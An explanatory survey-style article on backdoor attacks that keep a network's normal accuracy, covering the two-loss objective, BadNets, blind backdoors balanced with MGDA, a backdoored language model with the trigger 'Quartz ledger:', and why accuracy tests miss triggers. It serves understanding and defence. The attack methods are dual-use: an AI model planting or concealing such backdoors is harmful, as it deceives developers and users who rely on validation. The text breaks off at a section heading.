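# Backdoor attacks that preserve a neural network's normal behaviour

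## What a backdoor is and why a normal accuracy test misses it

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves normally. The attacker chooses the trigger, which may be a patch of pixels, an object in front of a camera or a phrase in a sentence. The attacker also chooses the target, which is the output the network gives when the trigger is present. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) date the surge of research on such attacks to 2017. They describe a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-framed glasses as an administrator, and a driving system that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when a note is stuck on it. Either system could pass the accuracy tests that developers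 normally run.

### Training and testing a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It takes an image or a sentence as a list of numbers. Successive layers multiply these numbers by weights, add up the results and pass them through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces an output, such as a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. Developers start with random weights, or those of an existing model, and adjust them using examples.

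Correcting the weights requires a measure of error, called the loss. For a single example, the loss is a number that is small when the network's output is close to the right answer. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer works out how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss (these slopes together make up the gradient), then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure works on whatever loss the trainer supplies, and a loss for a hidden behaviour is no harder to write down than a loss for the intended one.

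A network can fit its training examples by memorising them, so developers measure its accuracy on a test set of examples kept out of training. If the test set is large, this accuracy is a good estimate of how often the network will be right on further inputs of the same kind. Each type of input affects the estimate roughly in proportion to how often it appears in the test set, so the estimate provides almost no information about inputs that rarely appear there.

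### Two conditions and one objective

A backdoored network gives the correct output on clean inputs, which lack the trigger, and the target output on triggered ones. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) states these two conditions formally. In slightly simpler notation, they are f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = t, where f is the backdoored network, x a clean input, y its correct label, T the operation that inserts the trigger, and t the target. Real attacks meet the conditions on most inputs but not all. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) allows for this by requiring the target output only with high probability. It calls the first condition "clean accuracy preservation" and the second "attack success".

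In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, Khilar (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. On a fraction of the training questions, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front and changed the answer to match the user's suggestion. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the trained model still answers Lima, unless the phrase comes first, in which case it answers Quito.

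An attacker who controls the training can express both conditions in a single loss:

L(θ) = α · C(θ) + β · B(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. C is the compensatory loss, the average penalty for changed or worse behaviour on clean inputs. B is the backdoor loss, the average penalty for failing to give the target on triggered inputs. The positive numbers α and β set how much each penalty counts, and gradient descent lowers the weighted total, L. Only the ratio of α to β affects where the minimum lies, since doubling both just doubles L. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) uses this form, with an optional extra term for evading a defence.

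The backdoor loss cannot produce a backdoor by itself. A network that always outputs the target, whatever its input, has a backdoor loss of zero but is useless even to the attacker. The compensatory loss confines the target to triggered inputs. When α is too small relative to β, the network performs worse on its normal task or outputs the target on clean inputs too. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an example of the second failure. Its method uses two purpose-built losses, one of which keeps the model's behaviour normal on clean data. With plainer losses in place of both, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of clean inputs, while the model's score on a standard measure of caption quality fell only from 115.0 to 109.7.

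When β is too small, the network does not learn the backdoor. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) shows this in distillation, where a "student" network trains to copy the outputs of a "teacher" network. The teacher was clean and accurate, and a second term in the loss trained the student on labels that included the attacker's. As the weight moved from these labels to the teacher, accuracy on clean images rose, and the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell from above 80% to near zero. An attacker who can watch the training adjusts the weights until the network performs both tasks well. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume the attacker cannot watch the training, so their attack code computes the weights automatically.

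"Compensatory loss" is a descriptive term, and the literature has no standard one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the term "main-task loss". *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) has "clean" and "backdoor" losses. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which plants triggered behaviour for useful purposes, has "original" and "functional" losses. In *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025), which covers image generators, the protective part consists of a "quality" loss and a "retention" loss. Other papers use the terms "utility loss" or "anchoring loss". More importantly, some versions compare the network's outputs with the correct answers, while others compare them with the outputs of a reference model, a trusted clean version of the same network.

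### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and leakage

Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model produces the attacker's target output. Khilar's models had a clean accuracy of about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor, and an attack success rate of about 1.00.

An attack's success rate needs a baseline, because a clean model will sometimes output the attacker's target label anyway. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored a film review classifier to label any review containing the name "Ed Wood" as positive. The success rate was 98%, but a model without the backdoor labelled 53% of the same inputs positive, as expected with only two possible labels.

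Leakage is the share of clean inputs on which the backdoor fires by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports it for language models that call software tools and have backdoors that send out the user's data. On 5,000 ordinary requests, one-word triggers fired by accident in 0.8 to 1.2% of cases, depending on the model, which is 40 to 60 unexplained transmissions. Five-word triggers did so in 0.1% of cases, or about five. The attack success rate was above 94% throughout and rose with the length of the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme on detecting backdoors, describes a wider category called "side-effect inputs", which are inputs without the trigger on which the backdoored model's output differs from a benign model's, whether or not the new output is the target.

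A user who does not know the trigger can compute only one of the three measures, clean accuracy. Measuring attack success requires triggered inputs, and measuring leakage requires a way to recognise the target.

### Why the two tasks seldom conflict

A network can learn the backdoor task without losing accuracy on its normal task, because the two tasks conflict only on inputs that carry the trigger. If the trigger is a pixel pattern that no natural image contains, no clean input has different correct outputs under the compensatory loss and the backdoor loss.

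Some triggers do occur naturally in clean inputs, but how often they occur limits how much the backdoor can lower accuracy on those inputs. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves this for networks that classify molecules, where the trigger is a fragment that a real molecule might contain. The proof assumes an idealised backdoored classifier that outputs the target whenever the trigger is present and otherwise agrees with a clean classifier. The two make the same errors on inputs without the trigger, and the backdoored classifier is right on inputs with the trigger whose correct answer is the target. New errors can therefore come only from clean inputs that contain the trigger and have a different correct answer, so the added error rate is at most the probability of drawing such an input. If one review in 10,000 mentions Ed Wood, the backdoor lowers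 accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured 91.3% accuracy with the backdoor and 91.4% without, and explain that only a few reviews in their test data contained the name.

A normal accuracy test would reveal a backdoor whose trigger is a common word. Suppose the attacker had picked "the". Nearly every review contains it, so a classifier with a working backdoor would call nearly every review positive, and its accuracy would drop to about half on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. No choice of α and β avoids this, because the two losses have different correct answers for negative reviews containing "the", and the weights only determine which task fails.

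The bound holds for an idealised classifier, and a real network might lose accuracy in other ways, since the same weights serve both tasks. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) examines this in a single artificial neuron that separates two overlapping clouds of points, a model small enough to solve exactly. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one cloud in the trigger direction and changes those points' labels. For small π, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², so poisoning 1% of the class has an effect of the order of one in 10,000. This happens because the poison moves the neuron's safety margins for the two classes by opposite amounts, so one class gains, to a first approximation, the accuracy that the other loses. Accuracy on each class separately does shift in proportion to π, but a tester would need a clean model for comparison to recognise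 the shift.

A formula for one neuron need not hold for large networks, but *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports similar results for several simple classifiers. Attack success rates were between 96.7% and 100% in every condition. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. On a harder collection of clothing images, the largest drop was 3.3 points, which occurred at a poisoning rate of 20%. A buyer who had set an accuracy threshold beforehand might reject a model over a 3.3-point drop, but a buyer with no clean model for comparison would have little reason to suspect an attack.

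### The arithmetic of a blind test

Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in a fraction p of inputs, and a tester who knows nothing about it draws n test inputs independently. Each input lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the whole test set lacks it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs and a test set of 50,000, this probability is about 0.95, so about 95% of such tests contain no triggered input and give the same result as they would if the backdoor did not exist. The tester would need about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger.

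A test can miss the backdoor even when it includes triggered inputs. If the trigger were a hundred times more common, appearing in one input in 10,000, the test set would contain five triggered inputs on average and almost certainly at least one. Getting all five wrong would lower measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. For a model that is right about 90% of the time, random variation in which 50,000 inputs are chosen for the test typically moves the result by about 0.13 points, more than ten times as much. Someone would notice the five errors only by reading through the errors one by one and seeing what those five had in common.

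For a trigger that the attacker invents and adds by hand, p is effectively zero, so a larger test set of natural inputs does not help, and the tester would have to guess the trigger. Khilar's model builds text from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which are words and word fragments, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about six billion billion four-token sequences, and the tester does not know that the trigger has four tokens.

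### Where the attacker gets in

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, the training code, the whole training run, or the finished weights. Someone who contributes data can add triggered examples labelled with the target. Someone who contributes to a software library can alter the code that computes the loss without seeing the data or the model. A company that trains models for customers controls everything, including α and β, and can check both tasks before delivery. Someone who obtains a finished model can change its weights and pass it on. Gao and colleagues count six "attack surfaces", but these reduce to the same four points. In collaborative learning, for instance, where many participants train a model jointly, a dishonest participant can poison local data or send back altered weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate defences, lists only data,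 code and weights. Control of the whole run should be a separate category because it lets the attacker correct a failed attempt before anyone else sees the model.

The point of entry also determines where the compensatory loss comes from. An attacker who can only poison data does not write a loss function. If a share r of the training examples carries the trigger and the target label, the victim's ordinary average loss is already (1 − r) · C + r · B, so the victim's own training supplies the compensatory loss.

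### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. The attacker leaves the network unchanged, exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, and usually has to compute a new alteration for each input. A backdoor requires changing the model before the attack, after which one trigger works on many inputs. Both differ from the older kind of data poisoning, which aims to make a model worse in general, so an accuracy test will tend to expose it.

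The attack most similar to a backdoor is the universal adversarial patch, a single pattern that misleads an unmodified network on almost any image. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor because it has much the same effect although nobody planted it. An attacker using a patch is limited to patterns the model is already weak against, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be anything the attacker likes, and triggers usually succeed more often. Because clean networks have such patches too, finding a pattern that flips a model's answers does not show that anyone tampered with the model.

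Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe that a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern is worse for the attacker than an adversarial patch, because it has the same effect but requires changing the model as well as the input. However, changing the model can let the attacker use a trigger as small as one pixel or switch the model to an entirely different task. It can also let the attacker use a trigger that other people supply, as when a stranger happens to mention Ed Wood in a review.

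The two techniques can also work together. One attack in the distillation experiments used images altered so that the clean teacher already gave the target output for them. The student learned this behaviour by copying the teacher, and the attack success rate stayed above 70% at every weighting, including those at which the ordinary backdoor had almost disappeared.

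## BadNets and the mixing of clean with triggered data

The standard way to plant a backdoor is to mix triggered examples into ordinary training data. The method goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University, who studied what happens when one party trains a network for another. Training a large image recogniser took weeks on many processors, so users often paid a cloud service to do it or adapted a model that someone else had trained. A "BadNet" is a backdoored network obtained in either of these ways.

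### The acceptance threshold

In the outsourced setting, the user sends the trainer a training set and a description of the network (how many layers, how large, which non-linear function). The trainer sends back weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer and has kept a private validation set, which consists of labelled examples that the trainer never sees. The user accepts the network only if

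A(F, V) ≥ a*

where A(F, V) is the accuracy of the returned network F on the validation set V, and a* is a threshold. The threshold might come from the user's knowledge of the task, from a simpler model that the user trained in-house, or from a contract.

Under this rule, the attacker's first constraint is to keep clean accuracy at or above a*. The attacker cannot measure accuracy on V but can estimate it on held-out training data, and the estimate is good if both sets come from the same source. The rule covers only average accuracy, so if an honestly trained network would score 95% and the threshold is 90%, the backdoored network can score five points lower, even if all the additional errors fall in one class.

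The attacker may want the network to give triggered inputs a chosen label or, in an untargeted attack, any wrong label. Gu and colleagues allow the attacker to achieve this by any means, including adding training data, changing the training settings and setting the weights by hand.

### Two networks in one

A backdoor would be easy to build if the attacker could add parts to the network. One network would classify the image as usual, and a second would detect only the trigger. A merging layer would output the first network's answer unless the second detected the trigger, in which case it would output the attacker's target label. Clean accuracy would not change as long as the second network never detected a trigger in a clean image.

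But the user specified the architecture and would notice the additions. An expanded journal version, *BadNets* (2019), by Gu, Liu and colleagues, therefore calls this design an invalid attack. The attacker instead has to find weights that make the user's own architecture behave like the larger network. Gu and colleagues searched for such weights by training, without proving that they exist.

### The compensatory loss hidden in the data

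Their method was to pick training images at random, add copies with the trigger on them, give the copies the attacker's labels and train the network on everything together. The compensatory loss then comes from the ordinary average loss, as with any poisoned data. If a share r of N examples carries the trigger, the total is a sum of (1 − r)N clean terms and rN triggered terms, and dividing by N gives

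L = (1 − r) · C + r · B

The weights α and β on the clean loss C and the backdoor loss B are thus 1 − r and r, so the attacker sets them by choosing how many triggered images to add. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same identity, written as a mixture of two data distributions.

With r = 10%, a set of 1,000 images has 900 clean and 100 triggered ones, and L = 0.9 · C + 0.1 · B. Suppose three classifiers of digits each put 98% probability on the digit they choose and spread the other 2% evenly over the remaining nine. A correct answer gives a loss of 0.02 and a wrong one a loss of about 6.1. In this example, all ten digits are equally common in the clean images, and the triggered images all show digits other than the target.

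- A network that ignores the trigger has C = 0.02 and B = 6.1, so its total loss is 0.63.
- A network that always outputs the target is right on only a tenth of the clean images. It has C = 5.5 and B = 0.02, for a total of 4.95.
- A network that performs both tasks has a total of 0.02.

Gradient descent is therefore more likely to produce the backdoored network than either of the others, and failing the clean task adds about eight times as much to the loss as missing the backdoor.

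The identity also limits the loss on each task. Neither loss can be negative, so C is at most L/(1 − r) and B is at most L/r. If training at r = 10% reaches a total loss of 0.02, the clean loss is at most about 0.022, while the backdoor loss could be as high as 0.2. A small poisoned share therefore gives a tight bound on the clean loss but a loose one on the backdoor loss. Wang and colleagues prove similar bounds for errors on new inputs, with the same factors 1/(1 − r) and 1/r and an added term that grows when triggered inputs resemble clean ones. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives the clean-data factor as 1/(1 − k/n) for k poisoned examples among n, which is about 1.001 for ten examples in 10,000.

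The added term matters in practice because a faint trigger makes the two tasks harder to tell apart. When Wang and colleagues raised the brightness of a corner patch on images of handwritten digits from 3 to 30 out of 255, the attack success rate rose from 91% to 99% and clean accuracy from 89% to 99%.

Mislabelled data lowers accuracy much more when it has no trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares the two cases on handwritten digits. Giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 7.05 points. Relabelling the same share as the target class and stamping a white square on each image lowered it by 0.25 points. The square lets the classifier learn the wrong labels as a separate rule, whereas random wrong labels contradict the correct labels on similar images.

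The identity describes the goal of training, which a particular model may not reach. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) gradually increased the weight on the backdoor loss and measured how quickly different classifiers learned the backdoor. Some classifiers under strong regularisation, an extra penalty that keeps the learned function simple, were accurate on clean images but did not learn the backdoor at all.

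### Handwritten digits

The first experiments in *BadNets* used MNIST and a small standard network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and two fully connected layers. A copy trained only on clean data had an error rate of 0.50%. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean image contained the trigger.

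In the single-target attack, the network was trained to classify one digit as another whenever the trigger was present. The researchers trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs of true and target digits, using the single-pixel trigger. Error on clean images ranged from 0.45% to 0.67%, at worst 0.17 percentage points above that of the network without a backdoor. The backdoored networks failed to output the target digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

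The all-to-all attack is a harder test of whether one network can both classify clean images correctly and misclassify triggered ones as the attacker intends. The trigger raises the network's answer by one, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. The network cannot give a fixed answer when it detects the pixel, because it still has to read the digit. Clean error was 0.48%, slightly below the honest network's, and the attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images. Error rates for individual digits moved slightly in both directions. For example, the error on clean 4s rose from 0.20% to 0.40%, while the error on clean 7s fell from 0.58% to 0.39%.

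Gu and colleagues also tested poisoned shares of 10%, 33% and 50%, which correspond to weights of 0.9, 0.67 and 0.5 on the clean loss in the identity. As expected, clean error rose with the share and error on triggered images fell, but the differences were small. All the error rates were between roughly 0.5% and 1.1%, so the attack worked even at 10%.

For some of the digit attacks, the training error did not settle until the researchers changed the step size or the number of images per step. An outsourced trainer can make these changes, but someone who only contributes data cannot, so the results do not show that every attack would work by poisoning the data alone.

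Later researchers have kept the design as a standard test, often with far fewer triggered images. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) include BadNets as a classic baseline among 20 attacks, with 0.1% to 10% of the training data poisoned. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses BadNets to produce 200 backdoored "twins" of clean image classifiers. Each twin has the same architecture, settings and random seed as its clean counterpart, and differs only in that 5% to 50% of its training data is poisoned.

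### American traffic signs

The second set of experiments used a system that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The data consisted of 8,612 images. Gu and colleagues pasted a sticker about the size of a Post-it note onto signs in the images as a trigger. The sticker was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, and they scaled it to the sign but did not adjust it for the angle of view. The backdoored networks were trained to classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit.

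| Accuracy on clean images (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| **Attack success rate (%)** | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

*BadNets* reports that the backdoors lower clean accuracy by less than 1%. This is true of the yellow square, which lowered it by 0.7 points, and the flower, which did not lower it at all, but the bomb lowered it by 2.9 points. A user who required 89% clean accuracy would have accepted the yellow square and flower networks and rejected the bomb network.

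Accuracy changed more on individual classes than on average. All three backdoored networks became worse at recognising clean speed-limit signs, with a drop of 12 percentage points for the network trained on the bomb trigger, and slightly better at recognising warning signs. Speed limit was the attacker's target class, though Gu and colleagues do not explain the drop. A user who compared accuracy on each class with that of an honest network would have had reason to question all three.

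In an untargeted version of the attack with the yellow square, the network was trained to give any sign with the sticker a wrong label, no matter which. It classified only 1.3% of these signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the honestly trained network, but its accuracy on clean signs was 3.6 points lower, at 86.4%.

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a backdoor trained on digitally pasted stickers can respond to a physical one, though one photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate.

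### Inside the backdoored networks

The digit networks contained something like the separate trigger-recogniser. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to detect only the trigger, whether it was the single pixel or the pattern.

Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so that the network has to build its detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, however, three groups of neurons were active when the sticker was present and inactive when it was absent. The trigger had no visible effect on the average activity of the other neurons. The network had learned both tasks without a change to its architecture, and partly in separate neurons. Clean validation images would never activate the three groups, so they suggest that inspectors look for parts of a network that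 stay inactive during validation.

### Retraining for Swedish signs

Many users download a trained network and adapt it to a related task, a practice called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this by adapting the backdoored network for American signs, as such a user might, to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

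The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from an American one without a backdoor, so the user would have no reason to complain. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The user's own training maintained clean accuracy on the new task, and the attacker took no part in that training and supplied no Swedish data.

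The same neurons fired on triggered Swedish signs as on American ones. Retraining did not disable them, probably because they are inactive on clean images. Gradient descent changes the weight on a connection in proportion to the activity passing through it, so the new layers could barely learn to ignore these neurons.

The attacker can amplify the effect before releasing the American network by multiplying the weights leading into these neurons by a factor k. The often-quoted 25% loss in accuracy comes from this strengthened attack. At k = 20, accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, about 25 points below that of the honestly trained network on the same signs. Accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%. Gu and colleagues describe this drop in clean accuracy as 3%, but their figures show a drop of 4.4 points from the honestly trained network. At k = 100, accuracy was 30.8% on triggered signs and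 59.4% on clean ones, and a user with any reasonable accuracy threshold would probably have rejected the model.

An attacker would still have to get the network to the user, which Gu and colleagues found would not be hard. They examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of trained models. Of 27 model pages, 20 listed no cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that lets a user check that a file is unaltered. One popular model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch. In Keras, another widely used system, a bug made the download function accept files with the wrong hash.

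### Same accuracy, different answers

Training on mixed data teaches the network to label clean inputs correctly, but the average loss does not compare its answers with those of a clean network. It can therefore make different mistakes and still have the same accuracy. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, trained a BadNet from scratch on small colour photographs and measured 94.74% clean accuracy, against 94.72% for the clean model. The correlation between which images each model got right was only 0.547, which implies that one model was right and the other wrong on about 450 of the 10,000 test images. Two clean networks trained from different random starting weights also disagree on some images, so such differences do not prove that a network has a backdoor, but anyone who ran the new network alongside a trusted reference model would see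 them.

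## Blind backdoors and the balancing of two losses

An attacker who poisons training data sets the weights of the two losses by choosing how many triggered examples to add. At the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, of Cornell Tech, presented an attack they call "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker alters the code that computes the loss in a library that other people use to train their own models, and the altered code calculates the weights during training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat planting a backdoor as multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, and use a method from that field to balance conflicting tasks.

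### Clean data and altered code

Ordinary training code computes a loss on each batch, a small group of training examples. The altered code also makes triggered copies of those examples, gives them the attacker's labels and computes a second loss on them. It then returns a weighted sum of the two losses instead of the first loss alone. Because the code makes its own triggered examples, a developer who trains only on trusted data still gets a backdoored model.

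The attacker has to know the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data, but not the particular images or the training settings. The kind of data affects the choice of trigger. White pixels, for example, would be a poor trigger for a model that classifies photographs of the Arctic.

Unlike an attacker who watches the training, a blind attacker cannot adjust the weights on the two losses by experiment, because they get no measurements and cannot change the code once developers have installed it. Weights that work for one network and data set may fail on another. Even for a known network and data set, one fixed pair of weights may not give the best balance, because the gradients of the two losses change as the network learns.

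An earlier attack by an overlapping team did use fixed weights. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a system in which many participants, such as smartphones, train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the changes they send back. An attacker who controls one participant also controls its training, and can therefore choose the weights by experiment. The loss was α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano, where L_class measures errors on a mixture of clean and backdoor examples and L_ano measures how abnormal the altered model would look to the server. The weight α balances accuracy on both tasks against looking normal. The mix of data, with 20 backdoor images in each batch of 64, set the balance between the main task and the backdoor. In one experiment, the backdoor made an image classifier label cars with racing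 stripes as birds. One participant, selected for one round of training, raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without affecting the main task, although the backdoor then faded as the other participants kept training.

### The shortest combination of gradients

The blind attack computes its weights with the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012. In this section, "weights" means the numbers α and β that multiply the two losses, and the network's own adjustable values are its "parameters". At a given step, the code computes the gradient of the main-task loss, ∇C, and the gradient of the backdoor loss, ∇B, separately. It then chooses α and β to

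minimise ‖α · ∇C + β · ∇B‖², with α + β = 1 and neither weight negative.

The double bars denote the length of the combined gradient. If the two gradients are drawn as arrows from the same point, the allowed combinations end on the straight line between the two tips, and MGDA picks the point on that line nearest to the start. With three or more losses, the formula has one weight per loss, and the weights still add up to one.

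A network with two parameters is enough to show the effect. Suppose the main gradient is (1, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (−1, 1). Raising the first parameter then increases the main loss and decreases the backdoor loss. Training moves the parameters a small step against the combined gradient. To a first approximation, each loss falls at a rate equal to the dot product of its own gradient and the combined gradient (the sum of the products of matching entries).

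| Main weight, backdoor weight | Combined gradient | Fall in main loss per unit of step | Fall in backdoor loss per unit of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 (it rises) | 0.8 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.4 | −0.1 (it rises) |

In this example, equal weights do not reduce the main-task loss to first order. Both losses fall only if the main-task weight is between one half and two thirds. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) assigns 0.6 to the main task and 0.4 to the backdoor, which lowers both losses at the same rate.

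This range moves when the gradients change. If the backdoor gradient becomes three times as long, (−3, 3), the main weight has to be between 0.75 and about 0.86 for both losses to fall. An attacker who had fixed it at 0.6 would raise the main loss at every step. MGDA would give weights of 0.84 and 0.16, and both losses would fall at a rate of 0.36. A blind attacker cannot know the gradients' lengths or the angle between them beforehand, but the attack code can compute both when it runs.

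The shortest combination of the two gradients, d, is the point nearest the origin on the line segment between them. Moving from d towards either gradient therefore cannot reduce the distance to the origin, which means that the dot product of d with each gradient is at least ‖d‖². A small enough step against d lowers both losses unless d is zero. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) calls this exception a Pareto stationary point. With two losses, it occurs when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or when one of them is zero, and MGDA then stops.

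The guarantee covers the direction of each change but not its size. As *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) notes, the standard method often gives too much priority to objectives with small gradients. If the backdoor gradient in the example shrank to (−0.1, 0.1), as it might once the network had nearly learned the backdoor, the main weight would drop from 0.6 to about 0.1, and the main loss would fall at a rate of 0.008 instead of 0.2. This slowdown would matter most for a network that still had much of its main task to learn. In the experiments on general photographs, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov either started from a trained network or delayed the attack until the loss had fallen below a threshold. They introduced the delay to save computing time, but it also leaves most of the main training undisturbed.

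The formula can also be used for defence. *Patronus* (2025) describes a way to make an image generator hard to retrain for unsafe content while preserving its normal performance. This defence also uses MGDA, because the weights proved hard to set by hand.

### Four tasks and six results

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on four main tasks. In the table below, each arrow points from the value for the model without a backdoor to the value for the backdoored model.

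| Main task | Trigger | Main accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | Nine-pixel pattern | 69.1 → 69.1 | 0 → 99 |
| Naming the object in a photograph | Single pixel | 69.1 → 68.9 | 0 → 99 |
| Naming the object in a photograph | Toy in the scene | 69.1 → 68.7 | 0 → 99 |
| Reading a two-digit number | Two pixel patterns | 95.8 → 96.0 | 1 → 95 (multiply), 10 → 95 (add) |
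| Counting faces | Single pixel | 87.3 → 86.9 | 4 → 62 |
| Rating film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | 91.4 → 91.3 | 53 → 98 |

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov started from a trained network and continued its training for five passes through the data. They trained it to label every triggered image "hen". The physical trigger was a toy figure of the Android robot, which they represented during training as green and yellow rectangles. To test this trigger, they photographed the real toy at a zoo. They also trained a network from scratch with the pixel pattern and measured 65.3% accuracy on the main task both with and without the backdoor.

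The number-reading network was a simplified version of software that reads amounts on cheques. One trigger made it add the two digits and the other made it multiply them, so an image of 73 gave 10 or 21. As in the all-to-all attack on handwritten digits, the network still has to read the image correctly before it can give the attacker's answer. The clean network had 10% success at addition only because correctly reading a number from 00 to 09 also gives the sum of its digits.

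The face-counting network shows how far a backdoor's task can differ from the main one. Without the trigger, it reported how many people were in a photograph, as a system for measuring room occupancy might. With one pixel altered, it used the same five outputs to indicate which of four chosen people was present, or that none was. This backdoor was 62% accurate, the lowest of the backdoors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute this to using a network that wasn't designed to identify faces and having few photographs of the four people. An attacker who could read only the published counts could still use the backdoor to learn covertly who was in the room.

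For film reviews, the code replaced a random part of each copied training review with the name of the director Ed Wood and labelled the result positive. The test reviews included real ones that mentioned Wood. One complained that even he could have made a better film, and the clean model labelled it negative while the backdoored model labelled it positive.

The loss can also include a third term that penalises signs a known defence detects, such as a trigger that a tester could reconstruct. In these experiments, evading a defence reduced main accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

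### Automatic weights against fixed ones

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared MGDA with fixed weights on the number-reading network, which has three losses, one each for reading, adding and multiplying.

| How the code set the weights | Reading (%) | Multiplying (%) | Adding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76 | 0.99 | 9.59 |
| Fixed, 0.33 for each loss | 94.48 | 94.03 | 93.13 |
| MGDA | 96.04 | 95.47 | 95.17 |

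The paper's text reports an advantage of "at least 3%" in main accuracy for MGDA, but the figures in its table give 96.04 − 94.48 = 1.56 percentage points. That gain is still useful to an attacker. With fixed weights, the backdoored network was 1.28 points less accurate at reading than the clean one, and a buyer with a strict threshold might catch the drop. With MGDA, the backdoored network was 0.28 points more accurate than the clean one.

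The table includes only one set of fixed weights, with two thirds of the total on the backdoors. A larger weight on reading might have closed part of the gap, so the comparison does not show that MGDA beats the best fixed weights. Another experiment varied the share of triggered inputs in each batch, the method BadNets uses, and MGDA did better than every share tested. A narrower result would be enough for a blind attacker, who cannot run the experiments needed to find the best fixed weights or the best share.

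### Whether a tester would notice

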